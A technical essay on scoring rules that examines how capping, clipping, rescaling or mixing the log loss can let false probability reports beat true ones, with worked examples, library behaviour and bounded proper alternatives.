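*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a proper loss for comparing estimated probabilities of rare events with their known true values. The loss stays finite when the estimate is zero, but it gives the most weight to errors near zero, so it penalizes underestimates heavily. The capped log loss, by contrast, is flat near zero.

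A cap can also remove many rare outcomes whose combined probability is large. Suppose a machine has a 70% chance of running normally and a 30% chance of failing, divided equally among 600 kinds of fault, so that each fault has a probability of 0.05%. With a floor of 0.001, each fault is below the threshold, even after the other faults are dropped from the report. The best report therefore gives normal running a probability of 100%. Its expected loss is 2.072, compared with 2.322 for the honest report. If the forecast were only about whether the machine will fail, the 30% would be far above the threshold, and the honest report would be best.

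## Is clipping the reported probabilities safer than capping the loss?

Many programs avoid infinite losses by adjusting the reported probabilities before taking the logarithm, instead of limiting the loss afterwards. The two approaches can look almost identical in code, and sometimes they are equivalent. Whether a false distribution can score better than the true one depends on details such as whether the program also limits high probabilities and whether it rescales the probabilities after changing them.

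The credited probability is the number whose logarithm the program takes. The proof that the log loss is strictly proper relies on the reported probabilities adding up to no more than 1. The same proof works for credited probabilities if their total never exceeds 1, so no report can then score better than one whose credited probabilities equal the true ones. If the total can exceed 1, a false report with a higher total can sometimes score better than the true distribution.

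### Two outcomes, clipped at both ends

Suppose a question has two outcomes, and the program raises any probability below ε to ε and lowers any probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a report of (1, 0) becomes (0.99, 0.01). The resulting probabilities always add up to 1, because clipping raises one probability by the same amount as it lowers the other.

Let r be the true probability of one of two outcomes, and let x be its reported probability after clipping to between ε and 1 − ε. The expected loss is −r ln x − (1 − r) ln(1 − x), and its slope is (x − r) / (x(1 − x)). The slope is negative when x is below r and positive when x is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at x = r. If r lies between ε and 1 − ε, only the truthful report achieves this minimum. If r is below ε, the lowest expected loss that clipping allows is at x = ε. Every report from 0 to ε is clipped to ε, so the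 truthful report ties with all the others in that range.

A false report can therefore tie with the true one but never beat it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) states this as a lemma: the best credited probability is the true one if that lies in the allowed interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval. The same is true for every proper loss for two outcomes, because the expected loss also never falls as the report moves away from the truth.

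Li's experiments combine the verdicts of many AI judges into a probability that one answer is better than another, and clip it to between 0.001 and 0.999. Even a prediction that was certain of the right answer then has a loss of 0.001, which is noticeable when the best average losses are about 0.006. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores predictions of whether an AI agent will succeed at a task, clips them to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. That limits the loss to 13.8 and hides only differences between extremely small probabilities.

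### A floor without a ceiling

The protection disappears if the program raises low probabilities but leaves high ones unchanged. The next table shows the expected loss with ε = 0.01 when the true probabilities are (0.98, 0.02).

| Report | Clipped at both ends | Floor only |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0980 | 0.0980 |
| False certainty, (1, 0) | 0.1020 | 0.0921 |

Applying only the floor is equivalent to capping the log loss. A falsely certain forecast is scored as if it gave the two outcomes probabilities of 1 and 0.01, which add up to 1.01.

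Ye and colleagues offer a log score of this kind as an option for training their forecasting model. Their program first makes the reported probabilities add up to 1, then raises the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.001 if it is lower. They prove that reporting zero for an outcome scores better than reporting its true probability when that probability is below 0.001, although the threshold for the capped loss is about 2.7 times higher. Their main training runs used the Brier loss, which needs no floor.

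*RCProb* (2026), a method for extracting readable rules from a type of classifier, also applies a floor without a ceiling, but its floor is only 10⁻¹⁵. Reporting a false zero then improves the expected score only if the outcome's true probability is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to measure with any realistic dataset. The paper also reports the Brier loss, partly because it doesn't depend on the clipping.

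### Three or more outcomes

With three or more outcomes, clipping probabilities to between ε and 1 − ε can make them add up to more than 1. If ε = 0.01, a report of (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.01), which adds up to 1.01 because the ceiling removes 0.01 from the first outcome while the floor adds 0.01 to each of the other two. With N outcomes, a report that gives one outcome probability 1 has clipped values that add up to 1 + (N − 2)ε, which equals 1 only when N is 2.

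Suppose the true probabilities are (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). All three lie inside the allowed range, so clipping doesn't change the truthful report.

| Report | Credited probabilities | Total credit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) | (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) | 1 | 0.1555 |
| False certainty, (1, 0, 0) | (0.99, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.01 | 0.1479 |

Reporting zero for only one of the unlikely outcomes, and dividing its probability between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, gives an expected loss of 0.1467, which is lower than the expected loss from reporting certainty.

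The ceiling has no effect unless some reported probability is above 1 − ε. In the running example, where the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), the report (0.714, 0.286, 0) receives credits of 0.714, 0.286 and 0.01, as it does under the capped loss, and scores better than the true distribution by the same 0.0059. Clipping without rescaling therefore gives almost no protection against the distortions of the capped loss, including the large ones that occur with thousands of items.

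One remedy is to treat each outcome as a separate yes/no question, clip each reported probability away from both 0 and 1, and add up the losses. No answer to any question has a lower expected loss than the true probability, so no reported distribution has a lower expected total loss than the true one.

### Rescaling after clipping

Another remedy is to divide the clipped probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. If every true probability is at least the floor ε, this process leaves the truthful report unchanged, and no other report can score better. With a floor of 1%, for example, reporting zero for an outcome whose true probability is 2% no longer improves the score.

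Clipping still distorts the score when a true probability is below the floor. Suppose the true distribution is p = (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) and the floor is ε = 0.01, and that one report is p while another gives the third outcome zero probability.

| Report | After clipping | Total before rescaling | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) | (0.70, 0.295, 0.01) | 1.005 | 0.637816 |
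| (0.7035, 0.2965, 0) | (0.7035, 0.2965, 0.01) | 1.010 | 0.637791 |

The false report's loss is 0.000025 lower than the true one's. Under the capped loss, the gap would be 0.0050, about 200 times as large. Dividing the clipped probabilities by their total adds the logarithm of that total to the loss, whichever outcome occurs. The false report has the larger total, so the division adds 0.00496 more to its loss, which nearly cancels its earlier advantage of 0.00499.

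For a single outcome with a true probability δ below the floor ε, the gain from reporting zero is about δ(ε − δ). The gain is largest, at about ε²/4, when δ is half the floor, so this example is close to the worst case.

The gain can be much larger when many outcomes are below the floor. Suppose the machine has a 70% chance of running normally and 600 kinds of fault, each with a probability of 0.05%. With a floor of 0.001, clipping the honest report doubles the probability of every fault, so the total becomes 1.3 and rescaling reduces the probability of normal running to 53.8%. If a forecaster instead reports that normal running is certain, the total is 1.6 and rescaling gives normal running 62.5%, which is closer to the true 70%. The expected loss is 2.542 for this false report and 2.584 for the honest one. The gain of 0.042 is smaller than the 0.250 available under the capped loss, but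 it is not negligible, and the best report still puts the chance of a fault at zero.

### Mixing the report with a uniform distribution

A smoother method avoids clipping altogether. The program credits each item with

(1 − w) q(x) + w u(x),

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every item 1/N, and w is a small mixing weight. The credits always add up to 1 and none is below w/N, so w/N acts as the floor.

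The forecaster wants the credited probabilities to equal the true ones. Setting (1 − w)q + wu equal to p and solving for q gives the best report:

q = (p − wu) / (1 − w).

The forecaster exaggerates the report to cancel the mixing that follows. With three outcomes and w = 0.03, the floor is 0.01, and the best report when the true distribution is (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) is (0.711, 0.278, 0.010). Its expected loss is 0.6843, compared with 0.6861 for the truthful report. The truthful report is best only when the true distribution is uniform.

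This distortion is milder than the capped loss's in two ways. The best report differs from the truth by at most w/(1 − w) in total variation distance, or 3.1% here, however many items there are. And if every entry in the formula is positive, a reader who knows w can recover the forecaster's beliefs by applying the mixing to the report.

The formula gives a negative entry for any item whose true probability is below w/N. The forecaster can't report a negative probability, so that item is reported as zero and credited with the floor, w/N. The other items should then share the remaining credit in proportion to their true probabilities. If the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) and the floor is 0.01, the third item is credited with 0.01 and the other two share 0.99, giving them credits of 0.6965 and 0.2935. Undoing the mixing gives a best report of (0.708, 0.292, 0). If this step pushes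 another item's credit below the floor, that item is also reported as zero, and the forecaster repeats the calculation. Readers can no longer recover the forecaster's beliefs about items reported as zero.

Gressmann, Király and colleagues discuss mixing in *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2019) for forecasts of a number between 0 and 1, where the uniform density is 1 and the floor therefore equals w. They point out that mixing gives the same numbers whether it is part of the loss or part of the forecasting method. They prefer to make it part of the forecasting method, because a modified loss "is no longer proper." A forecaster who mixes before submitting still faces the ordinary log loss, and so has no reason to exaggerate first. Mixing raises the loss by at most −ln(1 − w) and limits any single loss to −ln w. For a weight of 0.01, these bounds are 0.010 and 4.605.

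Gressmann and colleagues also compare the mixture loss with the "cut-off" log loss, their name for the capped one. They argue that the two have nearly the same average when the mixing weight is small, and use this to justify the cut-off. Their stated bound on the difference between the averages fails near the floor. With w = 0.01, a forecast that gives the observed outcome a density of 0.01 has a cut-off loss of 4.605. Mixing raises the density to 0.0199 and lowers the loss to 3.917. If every observed outcome had that density, the averages would differ by 0.688, but the stated bound is only about 0.046.

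The mixture loss and the capped loss are not interchangeable, even if their averages differ only slightly, because different reports minimise them. In the running example, where both have a floor of 0.01, the best report for the 2% long shot is about 1% under the mixture loss and zero under the capped loss.

### Forbidding small probabilities

A scorer can also forbid reports that give any item a probability below ε, as the RAND researchers did. The true distribution then has the best expected score if it is allowed.

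If some true probabilities are below ε, the best report is the allowed one closest to the truth in KL divergence. To find it, the forecaster raises those probabilities to ε and divides the rest among the other items in proportion to their true probabilities. If that pushes another item below ε, the forecaster raises it to ε too and divides the remainder again. If the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) and ε is 0.01, the best report is (0.6965, 0.2935, 0.01).

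These are the same numbers as the credits in the mixing example, because the two methods offer the forecaster the same choice. Mixing with a weight of 0.03 among three outcomes can produce any set of credits in which each is at least 0.01, and no others. Under a minimum-probability rule, however, the reader sees the distribution that the loss scored, rather than the exaggerated report that produces it under the mixture loss. A scorer who uses the mixture loss could remove most of the distortion by publishing the credited probabilities instead of the report.

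When an unlikely outcome would be a disaster, overstating its probability is usually safer than reporting zero, but with many possible outcomes the overstatements add up. With N outcomes, the minimum reported probability can't exceed 1/N, and at exactly 1/N the only allowed report is the uniform distribution. For 50,000 outcomes, the minimum must therefore be below 0.00002 to be of any use.

### Clipping one's own forecasts

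Forecasters sometimes clip their own reports even when the rules don't require it. Ye and colleagues compare their model with a forecasting agent called BLF, and their version of BLF limits yes/no forecasts to between 5% and 95%. If an event really has a 2% chance, reporting 5% instead raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0018. If the agent forecasts 1% for events that happen 10% of the time, reporting 5% instead lowers the expected loss by 0.0112. This kind of clipping corrects for overconfidence, so it helps only if the forecaster is overconfident.

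Clipping can also lower the expected loss when some answers are recorded incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyses yes/no questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a fraction η of the answers reversed. A forecaster who reports every true probability has an expected log loss of ½ + η. The forecaster can lower this loss by raising forecasts below t to t and lowering those above 1 − t to 1 − t, and the best limit is t = 2η/(1 + 2η). If 5% of the answers are wrong, t is 9.1%, and clipping lowers the expected loss from 0.550 to 0.545.

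The log loss is still proper in this example, but it rewards accurate probabilities for the recorded answer. If an event has true probability r, the recorded answer is "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)r. An impossible event should therefore get 5%, and one with a 20% chance should get 23%. Reporting these adjusted probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.543, which is lower than clipping gives. Clipping only approximates this correction, and the clipped forecasts no longer describe the events.

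### What scoring libraries do

scikit-learn's *log_loss* clips every probability to between ε and 1 − ε. The limit is the machine precision of the numbers supplied, roughly the smallest relative difference that their format can represent. This is safe for two outcomes. For three or more, the function doesn't rescale the clipped values, so a false zero can score better than the truth.

Older versions rescaled reports to add up to 1. *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* (jeremiedbb and Lemaitre, 2024) removed that step and an option that let users choose ε. After that change, the function only warned about reports that didn't add up to 1. A report of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) would therefore have a loss of 0.105 whichever outcome occurred, whereas rescaling had turned it into one third each, with a loss of 1.099.

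Reviewers of jeremiedbb's proposal disagreed about whether to clip at all, but they kept the clipping. One argued that "eps=0 is the correct behavior", which would give an infinite loss when a prediction assigns zero probability to the outcome that occurred, and objected to modifying people's predictions. Another also leaned towards returning infinity but was unsure whether other parts of the library needed a finite number.

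The effect depends almost entirely on the number format. In 64-bit numbers, ε is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the distortion is negligible. In 32-bit numbers, it is about 10⁻⁷, which limits the dropped mass to 1.6% even with 50,000 items. In 16-bit numbers, it is about 0.001, and a forecaster could gain by reporting zero for an outcome with a 0.2% chance. Converting 16-bit predictions to 64-bit before scoring them avoids this, but any probability already rounded to zero stays zero.

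mlr-org's *classif logloss* (2024), a function for the R programming language, takes the probability reported for the outcome that occurred and clips it to between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. It doesn't rescale either, but its default limit is too small to matter. A user who raises the limit to 0.01 would get all the distortions in the three-outcome examples.

The table compares the methods at a floor of 0.01. The last two columns give the best report for an outcome whose true probability is 2% and 0.5%, respectively. For the methods with three or more outcomes, the true distributions are (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.295, 0.005).

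| Method | Example | Can a misreport beat the truth? | Best report for 2% | Best report for 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, clipped at both ends | Li | No, but it can tie | 2% | Anything from 0 to 1% |
| Floor only (the capped log loss) | Ye and colleagues | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Three or more outcomes, clipped at both ends | scikit-learn | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Three or more outcomes, clipped and rescaled | scikit-learn before version 1.5 | Only if a true probability is below the floor | 2% | 0 |
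| Mixed with a uniform distribution (w = 0.03) | Gressmann and colleagues | Yes, unless the truth is uniform | 1.03% | 0 |
| Reports below 1% forbidden | Shuford and Brown | Not if the rules allow the truth | 2% | 1% |

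## Can a loss be bounded and still be minimised by the truth?

A bounded loss can still be proper, meaning that the true distribution minimises its expected value. The Brier loss never exceeds 2, and the true distribution is always its only minimiser. The capped log loss fails because it is both bounded and local: it depends only on the probability given to the item that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, no useful loss can be bounded, local and proper at once.

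### Why a proper local loss has to be the logarithm

Suppose a local loss charges f(q) when the item that occurred had a reported probability of q. Take three items with true probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b, and start from the truthful report. If the forecaster moves a tiny amount h from the second item to the first, the expected loss changes by about

h · ( a·f′(a) − b·f′(b) ),

where f′ is the slope of f. If the bracket were negative, this move would lower the expected loss, and if it were positive, the opposite move would. The truth can be the minimiser only if the bracket is zero, so a·f′(a) must equal b·f′(b).

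The third item gets whatever probability is left, so a and b can be any two probabilities that add up to less than 1. Two probabilities that add up to more than 1, such as 0.9 and 0.8, must also give the same value of p·f′(p), because each can be paired with 0.05. Therefore p·f′(p) has the same value, say −k, for every p between 0 and 1. The slope of f is then −k/p, so f(p) is −k ln p plus a constant, which is the log loss rescaled and shifted.

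McCutcheon gives this derivation in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* and credits the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, whose 1966 work is also the basis for the truncated test scores. They saw the practical difficulty, asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?"

A loss of −k ln p grows without limit as p approaches 0, unless k is zero, in which case the loss is the same for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The only bounded local losses that are proper for three or more outcomes are therefore constant, except perhaps for an extra penalty on an exact zero. Such a loss gives all reports the same expected score unless one of them assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur. Under any other bounded local loss, there is some true distribution for which a false report has a lower expected loss than the truth.

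For the capped log loss, p·f′(p) is −1 above the floor and 0 below it, so the condition fails whenever a distribution has items on both sides of the floor. When every item is above the floor, as in the running example of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), the condition holds. But it only rules out improvements from small changes to the distribution, and the false distribution that scores better in this example is far from the true one.

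The derivation assumes that f has a slope everywhere, so it doesn't cover a loss with jumps, such as one that awards points for bands of probability. McCutcheon removes this assumption for any strictly decreasing loss. The proof uses small finite changes in probability instead of slopes, and shows that the drop in f over one short interval nearly determines the drop over any other interval of the same length. A jump at one probability would therefore require similar jumps everywhere, which a finite loss can't have.

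With two outcomes, b is 1 − a, so the condition only links the slope at a to the slope at 1 − a. Many bounded losses satisfy it, including (1 − q)², which is half the Brier loss. McCutcheon gives a strictly proper example with jumps, which adds 3 to (1 − q)² when q is below 1/3, 1 when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing when q is above 2/3. This loss never exceeds 4.

### Using the whole report

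Once there is a third outcome, a false report can have a lower expected loss than the truth under the simple loss (1 − q)². In the running example, the truthful report has an expected loss of 0.227, while the false report (0.714, 0.286, 0) has 0.220. The Brier loss prevents this by also adding the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not occur. Under the full Brier loss, the truthful report has an expected loss of 0.4312 and the false report 0.4318.

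The spherical loss, 1 − q(x)/√(Σ q(y)²), always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the probability that the report q gives to the outcome x by the length of q as a vector, which removes any advantage from exaggeration. For a given true distribution, the expected loss then depends only on the angle between q and the truth, and it is lowest when they point in the same direction. Since the probabilities in each add up to 1, the two distributions must then be equal.

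A similar addition repairs the capped log loss. Parry and colleagues describe the proper losses that consist of a local term plus a term that depends only on the report. Once the local term is chosen, their formula fixes the other up to a constant. Applied to the capped log loss with floor ε, it gives

min( −ln q(x), L ) + Σ max( q(y), ε ).

The sum on the right is the total of the credited probabilities, which a false zero raises above 1. In the running example with a floor of 0.01, the truthful report totals 1 and the false report, (0.714, 0.286, 0), totals 1.01. The false report gains 0.0059 from the cap but loses 0.0100 through the new term, so it now scores 0.0041 worse than the truthful report.

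An item with true probability p and credited probability c contributes −p ln c + c to the expected loss. This is lowest at c = p, or at c = ε if p is below the floor. The truthful report always produces exactly these credits, so no other report can have a lower expected loss. Another report can tie with it only by moving probability among items at or below the floor. Subtracting the constant Nε keeps the whole loss below L + 1, however many items there are.

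### Building a proper loss from a curve

Proper losses come from curves that bend downwards. With two outcomes, let p be the true probability of an event. Each report has one loss if the event occurs and another if it doesn't, so its expected loss plotted against p is a straight line. If the loss is proper, the line for a report of 30% is the lowest of all the lines at p = 0.3, and likewise for every other report. The lowest points form the curve, and each report's line touches it where p equals the report.

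Conversely, any curve that bends downwards gives a proper loss. The tangent at q gives the losses for reporting q: its height at p = 1 is the loss when the event occurs, and its height at p = 0 is the loss when it doesn't. Savage showed in 1971 that this construction gives every proper rule for finitely many outcomes, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) explains. Savage's rules reward the forecaster, so his curves are convex, and with more than two outcomes planes replace the tangent lines.

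The slope of the tangent is the difference between the losses under the two outcomes, so a curve with bounded slopes gives a bounded loss. The curve for the Brier loss is 2p(1 − p), whose slope runs from 2 to −2. The curve for the log loss is the entropy, which becomes vertical at both ends, so a forecast that is certain and wrong has an infinite loss.

Even an improper loss has a curve of this kind, which gives the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve for each p. A scorer can make the loss proper by replacing each report with whichever one would have the lowest expected loss if the original report were true. With a floor of 0.01, the scorer would replace an honest report of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) with (0.714, 0.286, 0) and then apply the cap. The forecaster can then gain nothing by misreporting, although reporting 2% or zero for the long shot makes no difference to the score. Li,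 Hartline and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule breaks such ties.

### Mixing decisions at different thresholds

With two outcomes, a proper loss also measures how much people would lose by acting on a forecast. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the example of deciding whether to send an AI system's answer for human review. Releasing a faulty answer incurs a loss of 1 and a review incurs a loss of c, so it is best to review when the probability of a fault is above c. Compared with perfect foresight, an unnecessary review loses an extra c, and releasing a faulty answer loses an extra 1 − c.

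Different users have different costs, and a proper loss adds up the waste over all thresholds c, with some weight on each. The Brier loss weights every threshold equally. The log loss uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. If a fault occurs after a report of q, every threshold above q leads to a mistaken release, and the total waste is

∫ (1 − c) / ( c(1 − c) ) dc from q to 1 = −ln q.

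If the weight below ε and above 1 − ε is removed, the integral stops at 1 − ε, and lowering q below ε adds nothing to the loss. The result is the log loss of a report clipped to between ε and 1 − ε, minus the constant −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.010 when ε = 0.01. This loss is still a mix of threshold decisions, so two-sided clipping is proper for two outcomes. Reports below ε tie because no remaining decision depends on the difference between them.

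*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (Pruss, 2026) shows why a floor on the reported probability needs a matching ceiling to keep the rule proper. Any score for one outcome that never falls as that outcome's reported probability rises can be part of a proper rule, but it determines the score for the other outcome up to a constant, except possibly at certainty. So if the log loss for an event stops rising when the event's reported probability falls below 1%, the loss for the non-event must stop falling when the non-event's reported probability rises above 99%.

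Some users want to limit the range of thresholds a loss covers for practical reasons. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives versions of the Brier and log losses that cover only a chosen interval, such as 5% to 20% for a medical decision. It responds to a complaint that the ordinary Brier loss gives weight to thresholds no clinician would use.

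The weights can also be uneven. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* includes a bounded loss with weight c(1 − c)³, which is largest at a threshold of 25%. The loss is 1/30 if the forecast gives an AI agent no chance of success and it succeeds, and 1/60 if the forecast is certain of success and the agent fails.

This extends to three or more outcomes if we add up a separate yes/no loss for each outcome, as the Brier loss does.

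### What the bound costs

Bounded proper losses often give little reward for getting small probabilities right. The table shows how much three misreports raise the expected loss on a question with two outcomes. A negative number means the misreport has a lower expected loss than the truth.

| True probability and report | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss | Capped log loss, floor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
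| 50%, reported as 50.1% | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0000014 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1%, reported as 0.01% | 0.0014 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000004 | −0.0009 |
| 0.1%, reported as 0 | infinite | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 | −0.0010 |

Under the Brier loss, calling a one-in-a-thousand event impossible adds no more to the expected loss than misstating the probability of heads in a coin toss by a tenth of a percentage point. A forecaster therefore has little incentive to study the rare event, even though they have no incentive to lie about it.

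This weakness comes from the weights, and a bounded loss can do better. If a scorer clips two-outcome reports to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, the log loss never exceeds 9.21. Reporting zero for the 0.1% event, instead of its true probability, then raises the expected loss by 0.0014, about 700 times the increase under the Brier loss. The corrected capped loss has nearly the same effect when there are more than two outcomes.

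With many items, the Brier loss can penalise an entirely wrong report only slightly more than the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a truth that is uniform over half of N items and a report that is uniform over the other half. The report's expected Brier loss is only 4/N higher than the truth's, or 0.00008 when N is 50,000.

Bounding the weights also affects training. A classifier usually computes a number called a logit and converts it to a probability. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) notes that bounded weights limit the loss's gradient with respect to the logit, and so how much one example can change the model, but they also let that gradient vanish when the probability is near 0 or 1. If an event occurs after a model gave it a probability of 0.1%, the size of the gradient is 0.999 under the log loss and 0.004 under the Brier loss. Training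 with bounded weights is therefore slow to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

McCutcheon argues for the logarithm on different grounds, including an objection to any loss that isn't local. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy thinks the die would show a six with probability 1/3, and Beatrice thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, but the Brier loss is still different for each of them, at 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice.

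The Brier loss can also rank forecasters differently when the same forecasts are grouped differently. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If (1 − q)² is added up for the two cities, the second forecaster has the lower loss, 0.484 to 0.500. If the four possible combinations are scored as one question, the first has the lower loss, 0.750 to 0.844. The log loss gives each forecaster the same total either way.

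McCutcheon replies that a forecaster can easily avoid the infinite penalty. The penalty is only 27.6 even for an outcome the forecaster gave a probability of one in a trillion.

### Keeping a local loss by restricting the reports

Haghtalab and colleagues instead keep the loss local and accept only calibrated reports, in which the items assigned any given probability have true probabilities that average to it. Such a report can differ from the truth only by replacing the probabilities of a group of items with their average.

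In the running example, only five reports qualify: the truth, (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), (0.36, 0.28, 0.36), (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The false report (0.714, 0.286, 0) is not among them.

Their theorem covers any loss of the form f(1/q(x)), where f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards or is straight. Consider a group of m items to which the report gives probability t each. Their total true probability is then mt. If one of them occurs, the average value of 1/p(x) is

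Σ ( p(x)/(mt) ) · ( 1/p(x) ) = m/(mt) = 1/t.

The truthful report's average loss within the group is the average of f(1/p(x)). If f is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that this is at most f of the average of 1/p(x), which is f(1/t), the calibrated report's loss. The same holds in every group, so the truthful report is never worse overall. If f is strictly concave, it is strictly better than every other calibrated report. The proof needs strict concavity, but the theorem's statement omits it.

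The result holds even for the scheme that pays a forecaster the probability they gave to the weather that occurs. Calling the most likely weather certain would otherwise score better than the truth under this scheme, but that report isn't calibrated.

For the capped log loss, f(z) is the smaller of ln z and L. This function is concave, so no calibrated report scores better than the truth. But it is flat once z passes 1/ε, so the truth can tie with a report that gives items below the floor their average probability. With a floor of ε = 0.01 and true probabilities of (0.70, 0.292, 0.006, 0.002), reporting 0.004 for each of the last two items scores the same as the truth.

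### Why leave the log loss at all?

Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a finite sample can give a badly wrong estimate of a report's expected log loss, since it may miss an item to which the report wrongly assigns zero probability. Calibration removes the problem, because a calibrated report gives every item at least 1/N of its true probability. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate then grows roughly with the square of ln N for the log loss. It grows far more slowly for the log-log loss, ln(ln(1/q(x))), with the square of ln ln N.

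They also argue that the log loss makes a limited model devote too much of its capacity to rare items, as in their experiment with English words and 12% foreign ones. The data combined 36,663 English words, with frequencies from Project Gutenberg's books, and 16,409 French and German words. They used a trigram model, which chooses each letter of a word based on the two before it.

| | True distribution | Model fitted with the log loss | Alternative model |
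|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 7.45 | 11.25 | 12.26 |
| Log-log loss | 1.91 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Probability on the English words | 87.8% | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| Distinct English words in 10,000 samples | 2,497 | 815 | 957 |

The log loss gives a better score to the model that puts more than half its probability on strings outside the English list. This supports the paper's point that the best loss for a limited model depends on its purpose. It is weaker evidence for training with the log-log loss, because the paper didn't train a model that way. Its alternative model was made by raising each word's probability to the power 1.4, rescaling, and minimising the ordinary log loss on the result.

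Without the restriction to calibrated reports, the log-log loss would be dangerous to minimise, because it falls towards minus infinity as q(x) approaches 1 and so rewards overconfidence without limit. In the running example, the truth has an expected log-log loss of −0.63, while the report (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) has a lower one of −2.75.

### How realistic is the restriction?

A report that gives every item a different probability puts each item in its own group, so it is calibrated only if it is exactly right. Trained models usually give different items different probabilities. Changing the running example's truth to (0.701, 0.279, 0.02) is enough to break the rule.

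Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also analyse approximate calibration, which allows each group's total to be off by a small fraction. A report can overestimate some groups by more if their combined reported probability is small. It can never greatly underestimate a group, so it still cannot assign zero probability to outcomes that can happen. But if all the reported probabilities differ, approximate calibration still requires nearly every sizeable one to be close to the truth, which is most of what the loss was meant to achieve.

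A scorer could enforce the rule by grouping items with similar reported probabilities and replacing each group's total with its measured frequency. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this works with a number of draws that grows only slowly with N. But for 50,000 items and tolerances of 10%, their formula still gives more than 100 million draws, before constant factors.

Training is harder still, because a mixture of two calibrated reports is usually not calibrated. For example, the midpoint between the truth and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) is (0.595, 0.385, 0.02), which is not calibrated. A method that adjusts a model in small steps therefore can't simply move from one calibrated report to another, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave open how to design an efficient training method. Ordinary training on a capped log loss doesn't require calibration, so it doesn't rule out false zeros.

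## Which distribution do smoothly bounded losses favour?

A loss can also stay bounded by flattening gradually as the reported probability falls, with no cut-off. The best-known example is generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed for image classifiers whose training data contain mistakes:

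ℓ(q, x) = (1 − q(x)^a) / a, with a between 0 and 1.

As a approaches 0, the loss becomes the log loss, and at a = 1 it is the linear loss, 1 − q(x). Its largest possible value is 1/a, or 1.43 when a is 0.7. Because the loss is local and bounded, it can't be proper for three or more outcomes. Minimising it exaggerates the differences in probability between all the outcomes, instead of removing the unlikely ones.

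### A sharpened copy of the truth

The expected loss is (1 − Σ p(x) q(x)^a) / a, so the best report is the one that maximises Σ p(x) q(x)^a. Moving a tiny amount h of probability from item y to item x changes this sum by about

a · h · ( p(x) q(x)^(a−1) − p(y) q(y)^(a−1) ).

At the best report, no such move can help, so p(x) q(x)^(a−1) must be the same for every item. Therefore q(x)^(1−a) is proportional to p(x), which gives

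q(x) = p(x)^(1/(1−a)) / Σ p(y)^(1/(1−a)).

When a is between 0 and 1, the sum is a concave function of the report, so it has only one maximum. At that maximum, every item that can occur gets more than zero probability, because the rate at which the sum rises with an item's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a = 0.7. The exponent is 1/0.3, or 3.33. Raising the three probabilities to that power gives 0.1822, 0.0181 and 0.0005, and dividing these by their sum gives (0.908, 0.090, 0.002). The next table repeats the calculation for other values of a.

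| a | Exponent | Best report | Expected loss of the truth | Expected loss of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (log loss) | 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | (0.690, 0.256, 0.053) | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | 0.679 | 0.644 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | (0.908, 0.090, 0.002) | 0.616 | 0.546 |
| 0.9 | 10 | (0.999, 0.001, 0.00000002) | 0.563 | 0.444 |
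| 1 (linear loss) | none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.540 | 0.400 |

*A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) gives the same minimiser for the α-loss, which is this family with α = 1/(1 − a), and notes that it equals the truth only for the log loss. (Uniform distributions are an exception, since raising equal probabilities to a power leaves them equal.)

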